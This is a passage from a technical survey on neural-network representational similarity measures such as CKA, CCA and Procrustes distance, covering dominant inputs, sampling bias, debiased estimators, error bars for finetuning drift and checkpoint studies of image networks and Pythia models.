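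A plot of the last layer of the network trained for high similarity between all layers showed that a group of images from a single class had moved far away from everything else. The objective did not specify this solution. Training produced the kind of shift the theorem describes because such a shift changes CKA a great deal with little harm to the outputs.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar outcome for language models. The training objective penalised high CKA between models so that they would work differently. CKA fell, but the models' outputs stayed very similar. The paper also compared the gradients of the next-token loss at each layer, which show how a small change in each activation would affect the loss. CKA between the gradients stayed high, so the paper concludes that the models satisfied the objective without changing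 how they made predictions. The same objective did change the gradients in image classifiers.

### The images behind the bright squares

Earlier work had traced the bright squares in CKA heatmaps to a single direction that passes through many consecutive layers. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) found that a small group of inputs creates that direction. In a deep CIFAR-10 network, most images had small values along the first principal component, but a few had values orders of magnitude above the median. In one training run these dominant images all had blue backgrounds, and in another run of the same architecture they had white backgrounds.

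Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the background colour was responsible for the large activations by filling the whole frame with the colour of each image's top left pixel. In the first network, plain blue frames produced even larger activations than the photographs, and plain white frames did so in the second. Leaving out the most dominant 10% of images removed the bright square from the heatmap in all three training runs they examined. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough.

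A few images that produce large activations therefore cause both errors. Within a network, CKA between the layers in the square is high because the same few images produce large activations in all of them, however the layers represent the rest. Between two seeds, CKA is low because different images produce large activations in the two networks, even though both classify well. As the first component's share of the variance approaches 1, CKA approaches the squared correlation between the two representations' first components.

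A heatmap can also look stable while the representation behind it changes. Nguyen and colleagues saved checkpoints of one network over 300 epochs. The square was partly visible after the first epoch, and the heatmap hardly changed after the twentieth. But the layers in the square remained quite unlike their final versions, especially during the first half of training, and the dominant images kept changing. Nguyen and colleagues found this by comparing each checkpoint with the final model, and would have missed it if they had only compared the layers within each checkpoint.

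The network can perform well without the dominant direction. During training, Nguyen and colleagues penalized any layer whose first principal component explained more than 20% of the variance. The square disappeared, with no loss of accuracy and a slight gain on CIFAR-100. They caution that the penalty may have had other effects, so the gain can't be attributed to the square's disappearance alone.

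### Whether ordinary training produces these cases

Davari and colleagues don't advise abandoning CKA. They write that some of the transformations they studied "are not necessarily encountered in many applications", and their strongest warning is about models whose training is unknown, such as those downloaded from public collections. Heatmaps produced by optimizing a model toward a CKA target seem the least relevant to a finetuning study, since almost nobody finetunes a model that way. Such heatmaps prove that CKA scores don't always follow what a network does, but they don't show how often this happens.

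Dominant inputs are harder to dismiss because they appeared in networks that Nguyen and colleagues trained in the usual way. Those networks were large and had relatively small training sets, and Nguyen and colleagues left language models to later work. Some language models do concentrate variance in a few places, as Mistral did in the layer-fusion study.

Checkpoints of one finetuning run probably inherit the same dominant inputs from the starting model. That would usually keep CKA close to 1 even while the representations of the other inputs rearrange, and the score would drop suddenly if an input gained or lost its dominance. A researcher can check by removing the 1% of rows with the largest norms and computing CKA again. If the score changes a lot, it mainly depended on those rows.

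Subspace measures avoid some of these problems but have others. For example, CCA doesn't detect reweighting, and PWCCA is highly sensitive to the random seed. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and relating each result to the kind of similarity that measure captures. They consider Procrustes distance one of the easier measures to interpret.

### Benchmarks since 2021

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison so far, covering 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests use behaviour, checking whether a measure's scores follow differences in accuracy or in individual outputs among ten models that differ only in their seeds. Three others check whether a measure can separate groups of models trained with true or random labels, with or without a shortcut that gives away the answer, or with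 more or less altered data. The last checks whether similarity declines as layers get further apart.

The table shows some results for BERT models finetuned to classify sentiment. The first, second and last rows are rank correlations. The other three are areas under a precision–recall curve, where 1 means perfect separation. Jaccard similarity measures how many of an input's nearest neighbours both representations share.

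| Test | CKA | SVCCA | PWCCA | Procrustes | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.33 | −0.14 | 0.17 |
| Difference in outputs | 0.48 | 0.47 | −0.32 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Altered training data | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Distance between layers | 0.96 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

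No measure is best on every test, even for one model on one dataset. PWCCA orders the layers perfectly but is the worst of the five measures at nearly everything else. Its negative correlations mean that models it scored as more alike tended to differ more in behaviour. This may be partly because there were too few inputs. The sentiment dataset's validation set has 872 sentences and each BERT layer has 768 neurons, so even unrelated layers would have a mean squared canonical correlation of about 0.88. SVCCA is less affected because it discards the lowest-variance directions before computing the correlations.

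Across all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity did best on images. Procrustes distance always ranked in the top half, much as Ding and colleagues had found, and the CCA family was among the weaker groups. Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or the closely related distance correlation for language models, but that recommendation is based only on the final hidden layer of separately trained models, not on successive checkpoints.

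RSA did not stand out in *ReSi*, but it ranked first under a different criterion in *Measuring the Measures* (2025). Wu, Saha and colleagues tested how well four measures separate 35 image models into families, such as convolutional networks and transformers. They divided the gap between the average similarity within and between families by the spread of the scores. RSA scored 3.95, followed by soft matching, which pairs up individual neurons, at 3.59, Procrustes alignment at 3.03 and linear regression at 2.02. They didn't test CKA. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion assumes models from the same family should look alike, although models from different families may converge.

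*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) takes such conflicts as evidence that similarity has several dimensions. It reports that combining measures separates models better than using a single measure.

Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, made some progress on the cases that Ding and colleagues set as a challenge. Their method turns each layer's Gram matrix into the transition probabilities of a random walk between inputs. It then multiplies the matrices of several layers and applies CKA to the products, so the score compares whole networks instead of single layers. The score's rank correlation with accuracy was 0.41 on the antonym test, up from 0.23 for ordinary CKA, and 0.20 on the number test, up from 0.12.

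On *ReSi*, their method also raised the correlation with accuracy differences between BERT models from −0.06 to 0.43. Its correlation with output differences was lower than ordinary CKA's on BERT (0.40 against 0.48) but higher on the larger model SmolLM2 (0.66 against 0.52). Layers spread across the network worked better for accuracy, while the deepest layers worked better for outputs. A researcher would have to choose the layers without a known answer to check against. Khandait and Gerken say that no measure, including theirs, performs well on every test.

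### Comparing only near neighbours

Another response to outliers and dominant inputs is to stop comparing distant points. Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, start from the idea that high-dimensional data often lie near a curved surface of far fewer dimensions, called a manifold. Distances between close neighbours follow such a surface, while long distances cut across it. Their measure, manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA), works as follows:

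1. For each input, find its k nearest neighbours and set its similarity to every other input to zero.
2. Give the neighbours weights that shrink with distance, scaled so that each input's weights add up to the same total.
3. Center the rows of the resulting matrix, do the same for the other representation, and compute the cosine between the two matrices as in CKA.

The fixed total in the second step prevents an outlier from dominating the score. The matrix isn't necessarily symmetric, because A can be among B's nearest neighbours even if B isn't among A's.

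Islam and colleagues tested MKA on a spiral and an S-shape, both of which can be made by bending a flat strip without changing which points are neighbours along it. MKA gave the two shapes a high score, whereas CKA with an RBF kernel of median bandwidth gave them a low one. In another test, 500 points formed five concentric rings that merged one at a time, and a good measure should show similarity to the original shape falling steadily. CKA and SVCCA failed to put the stages in order, but MKA succeeded at every k they tried. When they repeated the test with two groups of points moving apart, CKA again gave low scores, while MKA settled at a higher, constant value.

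The advantage was less clear on trained networks. On *ReSi*, MKA had the best average rank for images, CKA clearly did best for language, and MKA did about as well as other neighbour-based measures on graphs. A simpler variant, which restricts ordinary RBF CKA to the k nearest neighbours, often matched or beat MKA. MKA's benefit therefore seems to come mostly from ignoring distant pairs, and less from the weighting in the second step. The simpler variant was more sensitive to the choice of k in the artificial tests.

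MKA also made the bright squares in heatmaps of a CIFAR-10 network fainter, and in the later layers they disappeared. This agrees with the finding that a few dominant images cause the squares. But those images do produce very large activations, so a heatmap without the squares omits a real property of the layers.

The test with two separating groups raises a similar question because it treats the distance between the groups as irrelevant. That is reasonable if a classifier only needs to tell them apart. A finetuning run that moved medical questions further from legal ones, without rearranging either group, would lower CKA but barely change MKA.

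## Sampling error, bias and small changes

The complaint that CKA is too noisy to follow finetuning could refer to any of four problems, which need different remedies.

| Problem | How it appears | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter | A different sample of inputs gives a different score | More inputs, and the same ones at every checkpoint |
| Upward bias | With few inputs, even unrelated representations score well above 0 | Debiased CKA, or calibration against shuffled inputs |
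| Domination | A few inputs with very large activations determine the score | Recompute without them, or clip large activations |
| Insensitivity | A real change barely moves the score | Report angles, and add a measure that gives weak directions more weight |

Only scatter is noise in the statistical sense. Subspace measures have their own versions of these problems.

### Chance levels

Ordinary linear CKA is well above 0 for unrelated representations unless the inputs far outnumber the neurons. To see why, suppose X and Y are n × p matrices of independent samples from a standard Gaussian distribution.

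1. The numerator of CKA, ‖YᵀX‖²_F, adds up p² squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX is a sum of n products of unrelated numbers, and its square averages n. The numerator is therefore about p²n.
2. The denominator is ‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F, and both factors have the same expected square. In XᵀX, the p(p − 1) entries off the diagonal again have squares that average n. The p diagonal entries are sums of n squared numbers, and their squares average n² + 2n. The total is pn(n + p + 1).
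3. Dividing gives p²n / pn(n + p + 1) = p/(n + p + 1).

Centering changes this only slightly, to p/(n + p). With 4,096 neurons and 1,000 inputs, the chance level is about 0.80. The table compares it with the chance levels of other scores for the same layer, using the CCA and neuron-space formulas given earlier for random subspaces.

| Score | Chance level | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs | 100,000 inputs |
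|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | p/(n + p + 1) | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| CCA, mean of squares | about p/n, at most 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Neuron-space overlap, k = 100 | k/p | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Shared nearest neighbours, k = 10 | k/(n − 1) | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

Using more inputs doesn't lower the chance level of neuron-space overlap. Implementations of CCA differ when there are more neurons (p) than inputs (n). Gröger and colleagues found that the mean canonical correlation peaked when p and n were about equal and then fell. This would happen if the mean were taken over all p directions, because at most n − 1 of them can have a nonzero correlation.

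Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a version of the CKA formula for layers of unequal width. They compared a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with random matrices that had the same number of rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. By their formula, the chance level rises from 0.07 to 0.71 as the number of columns increases. They also compared image networks with brain scans of people looking at the same pictures. Ordinary CKA barely fell when they shuffled the scans so that each picture was paired with the response to a different picture.

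Real layers usually have a lower chance level than random matrices of the same width, because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. Repeating the derivation with unequal variances replaces p with the participation ratio. A 4,096-neuron layer with a participation ratio of 50 has a chance level of only about 0.05 at 1,000 inputs, so width alone doesn't determine how biased a published score is.

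The bias also affects representations that really are related. Gröger and colleagues prove that for two representations with a fixed amount of shared signal, ordinary CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider and the number of inputs stays the same. In their Gaussian model, the expected score is roughly

chance level + (1 − chance level) × true CKA

With 4,096 equally strong directions and 1,000 inputs, ordinary CKA is about 0.98 when the true value is 0.90, and about 0.90 when the true value is 0.50. The measured drop from 1 is only a fifth of the true drop, so the bias understates drift. It can also create false differences. If the participation ratio differs between layers or grows during training, the chance level does too, and ordinary CKA may rise or fall for that reason alone.

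### Debiased and minibatch CKA

*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) traces the bias mainly to the diagonals of the Gram matrices. HSIC is meant to average over pairs of independently chosen inputs, but the ordinary formula also pairs each input with itself. An input is always similar to itself in both representations, so these n terms raise the score. Their effect shrinks as n grows, because there are n² terms in total.

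Debiased CKA uses an estimator of HSIC that Song and colleagues published in 2012. It sets the diagonals to zero, giving K̃ and L̃, and computes

HSIC₁ = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · 1ᵀK̃L̃1 / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

where 1 is a column of ones. The second and third terms do the centering without pairing any input with itself. One then uses HSIC₁ for all three quantities in the CKA formula. The result lies between −1 and 1, and unrelated representations score close to 0 on average, sometimes slightly below.

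A simple check is to shuffle the rows of one representation and confirm that the score falls to about 0. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) applied this check to layers of 1,024 and 2,048 neurons with 25,000 inputs and reported a debiased CKA of at most 0.00054. For random matrices of those sizes, ordinary CKA would be 0.04 to 0.08. Murphy and colleagues got a debiased CKA of zero on the shuffled brain scans. With the scans in the right order, the score was slightly positive for fMRI but not for MEG, a faster and coarser kind of recording.

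The minibatch version from Nguyen and colleagues computes HSIC₁ on batches of 256 inputs and averages each of the three HSIC terms over the batches before dividing. HSIC₁ has the same expected value for any batch size, so the averages converge to what one large batch would give. Averaging the ordinary HSIC instead would keep the bias of a 256-input sample, however many batches one used. With 4,096 equally strong directions, the chance level would be 0.94. A single pass uses only a small share of the available pairs because inputs from different batches are never compared. Nguyen and colleagues made ten passes over the test set.

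Debiased CKA still has some bias, since a ratio of unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or for squared Procrustes distance. They study the squared distance between the two centered Gram matrices instead, which adds and subtracts HSIC terms without dividing:

CKD² = HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2 HSIC(K, L)

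This quantity does have an unbiased estimator, but its value changes when the activations are only scaled up or down. Xiong and colleagues present it as easier to analyse than CKA but don't claim that it is better in general.

Reducing an estimator's bias can increase its variance. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) describes an estimator for Procrustes-type distances that lets the user set a limit on the bias. Lowering this limit makes the estimates vary more.

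Measuring only Q neurons from a much larger population causes the opposite error, making debiased CKA too low on average. Chun and colleagues show that for two representations with the same participation ratio γ, the score is multiplied by about 1/(1 + (γ − 1)/Q). In their synthetic test, two perfectly aligned populations with γ = 300 would score about 0.40 with 200 neurons sampled from each. They offer an estimator that corrects for both kinds of sampling. The correction matters most for brain recordings, since a researcher with access to a network's weights can use every neuron. Such a researcher should be wary of dropping neurons at random to save memory.

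### Null calibration

Most similarity measures have no formula like HSIC₁. Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any measure with a known maximum:

1. Compute the score s for the correctly matched inputs.
2. Shuffle the rows of one representation and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Pool all the scores and find the threshold τ that only the top 5% exceed.
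4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

With 4,096 equally strong directions and 1,000 inputs, τ is about 0.80, so an ordinary CKA of 0.98 becomes 0.18/0.20, or 0.90, which is the true value in the earlier example. In tests on synthetic data, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA. Shuffling takes little compute for CKA because it only reorders an existing Gram matrix, but CCA and Procrustes distance require a new matrix decomposition for each shuffle.

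Gröger and colleagues used the method to re-examine a claim that image and language models become more alike as they improve. Before calibration, linear CKA correlated at 0.86 with the language models' ability, and calibration reduced this to 0.45. The correlation for shared nearest neighbours, whose chance level is tiny, barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. Much of the trend in CKA came from the better models being wider and deeper.

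Depth matters because the original analysis reported only the highest score over all pairs of layers, and a deeper model has more pairs, so its highest score is more likely to be large by chance. One can correct for this by applying the same shuffle to every layer, recording the highest score for each shuffle, and calibrating against those maxima. A finetuning study that reports only its most changed layer has a similar problem. It should compare that layer with the most changed layer of a control run, not with a typical layer.

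Calibration assumes that the rows are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. Tokens from the same text aren't, so researchers studying language models with one row per token should keep each text's tokens together when they shuffle the rows.

Shuffling tests whether two representations are related at all, which is rarely in doubt for two checkpoints of one run. In the study by Gröger and colleagues, all 204 pairs of separately trained image and language models passed this test at the 5% level. Calibration therefore corrects the low end of the scale, but judging whether a score of 0.99 differs from 1 requires knowing how the score behaves near 1.

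### Scatter from the choice of inputs

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* measured how many images CKA needs to stabilize, comparing 64 vision models on subsets of ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. The subsets had 1, 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 images per category. Linear CKA changed little beyond 10,000 images in total. CKA with a narrow RBF kernel (a bandwidth of 0.2) needed 30,000, and across 500 random subsets of that size it still varied slightly more than linear CKA did with 10,000. A narrow kernel depends on close neighbours, so individual images affect the result more. Because each subset was drawn evenly across categories, the mix of categories did not add to the variation.

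These numbers are a useful starting point, but they come from comparisons between different models. Two checkpoints of one finetuning run are much more alike, which reduces the scatter if both process the same inputs. Identical checkpoints have an ordinary CKA of exactly 1 for any sample of inputs. As a rough rule, the error in 1 − CKA shrinks along with 1 − CKA. If the relative error is 10%, a drop of 0.2 is uncertain by 0.02 and a drop of 0.01 by 0.001.

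Xiong and colleagues prove a related result for their distance. With n inputs and N neurons sampled from each network, the variance of the estimated CKD² is at most a constant times

CKD² · (1/n + 2/N) + (1/n + 2/N)²

The first term shrinks as the representations converge. The input dimension doesn't appear in the formula, so natural images needn't require far more samples than simpler inputs. But the proof assumes the neurons are independent random draws from each network. Two checkpoints share their neurons, so the proof supports the rough rule only by analogy.

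When a CKA curve jumps around near 1 on fixed inputs, scatter from drawing different inputs can't explain the jumps, so they need another explanation, such as weights that moved back and forth. If the study drew new inputs for each checkpoint, the jumps could also be scatter.

Adding inputs reduces the scatter in a score but doesn't correct an unrepresentative sample. Yamins and Nayebi point out that the error from uniform sampling shrinks as the sample grows, whereas biased sampling converges to a different value. For example, a million prompts, 90% of them medical questions, will give a very precise score for mostly medical text.

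### When a few inputs decide the score

Scores scatter more when a few inputs have very large activations. The constant in Xiong and colleagues' bound depends on the fourth power of the activations, so an activation ten times the usual size counts 10,000 times as much. If 1% of the inputs account for most of HSIC, a random subset with a few more or fewer of them can give a noticeably different score.

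Nguyen and colleagues also tried RBF and cosine kernels on the image networks where a few photographs produced the bright squares. The squares were strongest with the linear kernel, but all the kernels were sensitive to the dominant images. Whichever kernel it uses, a drift study therefore still has to recompute the score without the dominant inputs, excluding the same ones at every checkpoint.

*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) limits large activations instead of removing inputs. It clips feature values at the 95th percentile of their absolute size, scales each input's vector to length 1 and then computes debiased CKA. Because of the scaling, CKA no longer detects whether finetuning made some inputs' vectors longer relative to others. A clipping threshold computed separately for each checkpoint could also change during training, so a drift study should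 use the reference checkpoint's threshold for every checkpoint.

### Why small changes disappear near 1

CKA is the cosine of the angle between two centered Gram matrices, so it changes little when that angle is small. Suppose finetuning changes the centered Gram matrix from K to K + E, where E is orthogonal to K (the products of their matching entries sum to zero). If the Frobenius norm of E is ε times that of K, then CKA = 1/√(1 + ε²), which is about 1 − ε²/2 when ε is small.

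| Size of the change, ε | CKA | Drop from 1 | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.6° |
| 5% | 0.99875 | 0.00125 | 2.9° |
| 10% | 0.99504 | 0.00496 | 5.7° |
| 20% | 0.98058 | 0.01942 | 11.3° |

Doubling the size of a change lowers CKA four times as much but roughly doubles the angle, so a plot of CKA makes the early part of a finetuning run look flatter than it is. Rounding hides even more of the change, because CKA rounds to 1.00 at two decimals for every change up to 10%, and to 1.0 at one decimal for changes of up to a third.

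Reporting arccos(CKA) keeps small changes in proportion. The angle satisfies the triangle inequality, as Xiong and colleagues note, so the net drift can't exceed the sum of the drifts between neighbouring checkpoints. Ten steps with a CKA of 0.99875 each can produce a net drift of at most 29°, or a CKA of 0.88. If each step went at right angles to all the others, the net drift would be about 9°. The sum of the steps minus the net angle measures how much of the movement did not accumulate.

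The angle is the same score on a different scale, so it adds no information and doesn't make a change easier to distinguish from sampling error. It also keeps CKA's weighting by variance. In the earlier example where 100 weak directions together held 10% of the variance, replacing all of them gives an angle of only 0.9°.

Squared cosines cause the same problem for subspaces. Turning every direction of a subspace by 3° lowers the mean squared cosine by 0.0027, and a 6° turn lowers it by 0.011. An overlap of 0.99 therefore corresponds to a typical turn of almost 6°, though it may look like no change. Reporting the angles solves this problem too.

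### When a small change turns a direction a long way

Principal directions can also have the opposite fault and move a long way when the representation hardly changes. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated neurons with variances of 1.00 and 0.99. The direction of greatest variance is then the first neuron's axis. Now let each neuron pick up 0.5% of the other's activity. The covariance matrix goes from

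[[1.00, 0], [0, 0.99]] to about [[1.00, 0.01], [0.01, 0.99]]

For a 2 × 2 covariance matrix, the angle φ between the first axis and the top direction satisfies tan 2φ = 2c/(λ₁ − λ₂), where c is the covariance and λ₁ and λ₂ are the two variances. Here tan 2φ = 0.02/0.01 = 2, so the top direction has turned by about 32°. CKA between the two checkpoints is above 0.9999.

The denominator, λ₁ − λ₂, is the gap between the eigenvalues of the original covariance matrix. The same covariance of 0.01 has much less effect when the gap is wide:

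| Variance of the second neuron | Gap | Turn of the top direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 32° |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 5.7° |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.1° |

When two variances are nearly equal, the inputs form an almost circular cloud in that plane, so no direction stands out much from the others. The 32° is a correct measurement of the top direction, but it is weak evidence of how much the layer changed.

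Sampling error has the same effect. With 10,000 inputs, the estimated covariance of two such unrelated neurons is typically off by about 0.01, as much as the change in this example. Two samples of inputs could therefore give top directions tens of degrees apart at the same checkpoint. Using the same inputs at both checkpoints removes much of this error from the comparison, because the error is nearly the same in both covariance matrices.

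The stability of a k-dimensional subspace depends on the gap between the kth and (k + 1)th variances. In the example, both directions stay in the same plane, so the two-dimensional subspace doesn't move. A study should choose k at a wide gap or show the gaps next to the angles. In many layers, the variances have no wide gap beyond the first few directions, so the angle for a single k is hard to interpret. This is another reason to report angles for a range of k.

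### A variant that weights the main directions equally

Saini, Shiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study of Low Ranked Self-Expressive Structures in Neural Network Representations*, tried to make CKA more sensitive to weaker directions. Their method, LRSC-CKA, comes from subspace clustering, which reconstructs each input's activations as a weighted sum of the other inputs' activations. It puts the reconstruction weights in an n × n matrix and uses this in place of the Gram matrix. In the noise-free version, the matrix depends only on the patterns of the leading components and not on their variances. The score is then

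Σᵢⱼ ⟨uᵢˣ, uⱼʸ⟩² / √(k₁k₂)

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of components kept, by default enough to explain 80% of the variance. If k₁ and k₂ are equal, this is the mean squared canonical correlation between the truncated representations. LRSC-CKA is therefore close to SVCCA with squared correlations and a lower variance threshold.

They tested it on small image networks by deleting principal components, smallest first, and correlating the score with the linear probe's loss of accuracy. A correlation near −1 means the score fell steadily as the probe got worse. The table gives the range of correlations over five networks per dataset, with each network's correlation averaged over its last five layers.

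| Test | LRSC-CKA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting weak components, CIFAR-10 | −0.95 to −0.93 | −0.62 to −0.44 |
| Deleting weak components, CIFAR-100 | −0.96 to −0.94 | −0.57 to −0.53 |
| Adding strong components, CIFAR-10 | −0.90 to −0.88 | −0.97 to −0.95 |
| Adding strong components, CIFAR-100 | −0.99 to −0.98 | −0.85 to −0.84 |

LRSC-CKA tracked the deletion of weak components much more reliably than linear CKA did. Linear CKA's correlations in this test also varied widely between layers, with standard deviations of 0.45 to 0.80. On CIFAR-10, linear CKA did better when the strong components changed.

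Deleting components is not the same as finetuning, and the 80% threshold can hide changes completely. In the earlier example, where an unrelated pattern replaces one with 10% of the variance, the noise-free version keeps only the unchanged 90% direction and gives a score of 1, while CKA falls to 0.99. In another test by Saini and colleagues, on networks with a different activation function, neither measure showed meaningful differences between networks that generalised well and those that didn't. LRSC-CKA is a reasonable second measure for changes in moderately strong directions, provided researchers repeat it at several thresholds.

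### Putting error bars on a drift curve

Error bars for a finetuning study need to separate variation due to the choice of inputs from variation due to the randomness of training. The procedure below works for both CKA and subspace measures.

1. **Fix the inputs.** Choose the texts and token positions before looking at any scores, and run the same ones through every checkpoint. Use debiased CKA, and report the number of inputs, the number of neurons and the participation ratio.

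2. **Subsample without replacement.** Draw a random half of the texts, recompute the whole curve and repeat this about 200 times. For a score that behaves like an average, the standard deviation across random halves is roughly the standard error of the full-sample score. Draw whole texts, because tokens from the same text aren't independent.

The more common bootstrap draws n inputs with replacement, so some repeat. *Local White Matter Architecture Defines Functional Brain Dynamics* (2018), a neuroscience paper, warns that these duplicates bias a distance-based correlation upward. The problem is just as serious for debiased CKA, because the kernel matrix of a bootstrap sample has on average n − 1 off-diagonal entries that compare an input with its own copy, almost as many as the n diagonal entries that debiasing removed. Xiong and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for their distance, but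 warn that it is unreliable when the distance is close to zero, as it may be early in finetuning.

3. **Compare within each subsample.** To test whether layer 20 drifted more than layer 10, compute the difference between them in every half and look at the spread of the differences. Scatter that affects both layers then cancels. Ding and colleagues used the same principle to compare similarity measures across finetuning seeds. They resampled 2,000 times, recorded the difference between two measures each time and called it significant only if the 95% interval excluded zero.

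4. **Repeat the finetuning with several seeds.** Subsampling shows how precisely one has measured a single run. It can't show whether another run, with the data in a different order, would drift by the same amount. Five seeds with 2,000 texts each will usually reveal more about a training method than one seed with 10,000 texts. Plot the spread across seeds separately from the spread across inputs.

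5. **Add a no-change control.** Run the starting checkpoint through the pipeline twice, with the same batch sizes and numerical precision as the real comparison. Any angle above 0° is then numerical error. For neuron-space angles, which don't require matched inputs, also compare two separate halves of the texts at the same checkpoint, which gives a cautious upper estimate of the sampling error. A stricter control continues training for the same number of steps on the model's original kind of data. If the finetuned model has moved 3° and this control has moved 2.8°, most of the drift probably has little to do with the new task.

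## Tracking training from random initialisation

A network that starts from random weights changes so much during training that CKA can move across most of its range, so sampling error matters less than in finetuning. The scores are harder to interpret, however, because the way they change over a run depends on the reference checkpoint, the spacing of the checkpoints and, for subspaces taken from probes, the randomness in training each probe.

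### Image networks over 4,000 epochs

Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, made unusually detailed CKA heatmaps of training. They trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 12 blocks, on small colour images. Training ran for 4,000 epochs, continuing long after the networks labelled nearly every training image correctly. For each layer, they compared about 1,100 checkpoints with one another, averaging CKA over four batches of 512 test images. Using more images made no significant difference.

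Many of the heatmaps show bright squares along the diagonal, where a layer stayed similar for a while and then changed. Sharon and Dar relate the squares to three phases of training, in which the network first learns general features, then memorises unusual or mislabelled images, and finally keeps changing after it fits the whole training set. In the vision transformer, the squares were clear and most layers changed at about the same time. In ResNet-18, the squares were fainter, and only some layers, such as the first convolution and the last block, changed in step with the phases. The squares were also clearer with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) than with Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients.

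The learning rate was constant, so a changing schedule can't have produced the squares. Their match with the training phases is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sharon and Dar used the CKA heatmaps themselves to place the boundary between the first two phases by hand. The squares were therefore bound to line up with it fairly well. The boundary of the third phase is independent of the heatmaps, because it marks where training error fell below 0.1%. The comparisons between architectures and optimisers are based on how distinct the squares look, and some of the SGD runs used a different learning rate from the Adam runs.

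Most surprisingly, Sharon and Dar found that late in training with Adam, the first layer of ResNet-18 was more similar to its random starting state than to its state at the epochs with the lowest test error. It was also similar to other random initialisations. The effect appeared in wide networks but not in narrower ones, and it vanished when they changed an Adam setting to effectively turn off gradient scaling.

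CKA for this layer was high throughout, reaching nearly 1 late in training. Davari and colleagues also found relatively high CKA between trained and untrained early layers, so high CKA doesn't mean the layer learned little.

Sharon and Dar's second measure supports this caution. They trained a linear probe on each layer at each checkpoint, then measured how often the probes from two checkpoints gave the same label to each of 1.25 million images made by blending training images. For the first layer, this agreement varied much more than CKA did. By this measure, the layer's return towards its random state was temporary, and the layer sometimes moved away again by the end of training. Some of the extra variation may come from the probes, since Sharon and Dar acknowledge that training them involves randomness.

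### Larger Pythia models settle earlier

Diehl Martinez and colleagues compared checkpoints of five Pythia language models with each model's final checkpoint. The models had between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and each was trained for 143,000 steps. The 27 or so checkpoints were closely spaced during the first thousand steps and 10,000 steps apart for most of the run. The inputs were the last batch of training text. The study measured what each attention or feed-forward layer added to the residual stream, not the residual stream itself.

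Activations in the larger models approached their final state sooner and with fewer reversals. At the 20% mark, the feed-forward layers of the largest model had an average CKA of 0.8, equivalent to an angle of 37°, while the two smallest models had a CKA of 0.5, or 60°. Even the largest model therefore still differed substantially from its final state, although the paper describes nearly all its layers as stable by then.

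Learning rate, as well as model size, may explain this difference. The 70-million-parameter model trained with a peak learning rate of 0.001, about six times that of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Larger steps could keep a small model's representations changing for longer. All the models also followed a schedule that lowered the learning rate over the run, which would slow changes in their representations whether or not they had finished learning.

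Diehl Martinez and colleagues suggest that how early a layer converges is linked to the effective rank of its weights, which they divide by its maximum so that models of different widths are comparable. They labelled each layer as converging early or late and as having high or low effective rank, then correlated the two labels. A layer counted as converging early if its CKA with its final state reached 0.45, which is still an angle of 63°, within the first 10% of training. For the attention weights, the correlation was between 0.73 and 1.00, but the perfect correlations come from the two smallest models, which have only six and 12 layers. For the feed-forward weights, it fell from 0.63 in the smallest model to 0.11 in the largest. They describe the relationship as purely correlational.

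Layers near the input settled first in every Pythia model, as they had in the image networks that Raghu and colleagues measured with SVCCA. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) reports a similar order using a third kind of measure, which describes each layer by a dictionary built from its activations and compares dictionaries every 10,000 steps. The first two layers matched their final dictionaries during the last third of training, but no other layer did so before the end. At the last checkpoint before the end, deeper layers were progressively less similar to their final state.

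This order conflicts with the synchronised changes in Sharon and Dar's vision transformer. The choice of activations may explain part of the difference. A transformer block's output contains everything that earlier blocks added to the residual stream, so a change in one block also appears in the outputs of later blocks. Measuring each step's own contribution, as the Pythia study did, removes some of this overlap.

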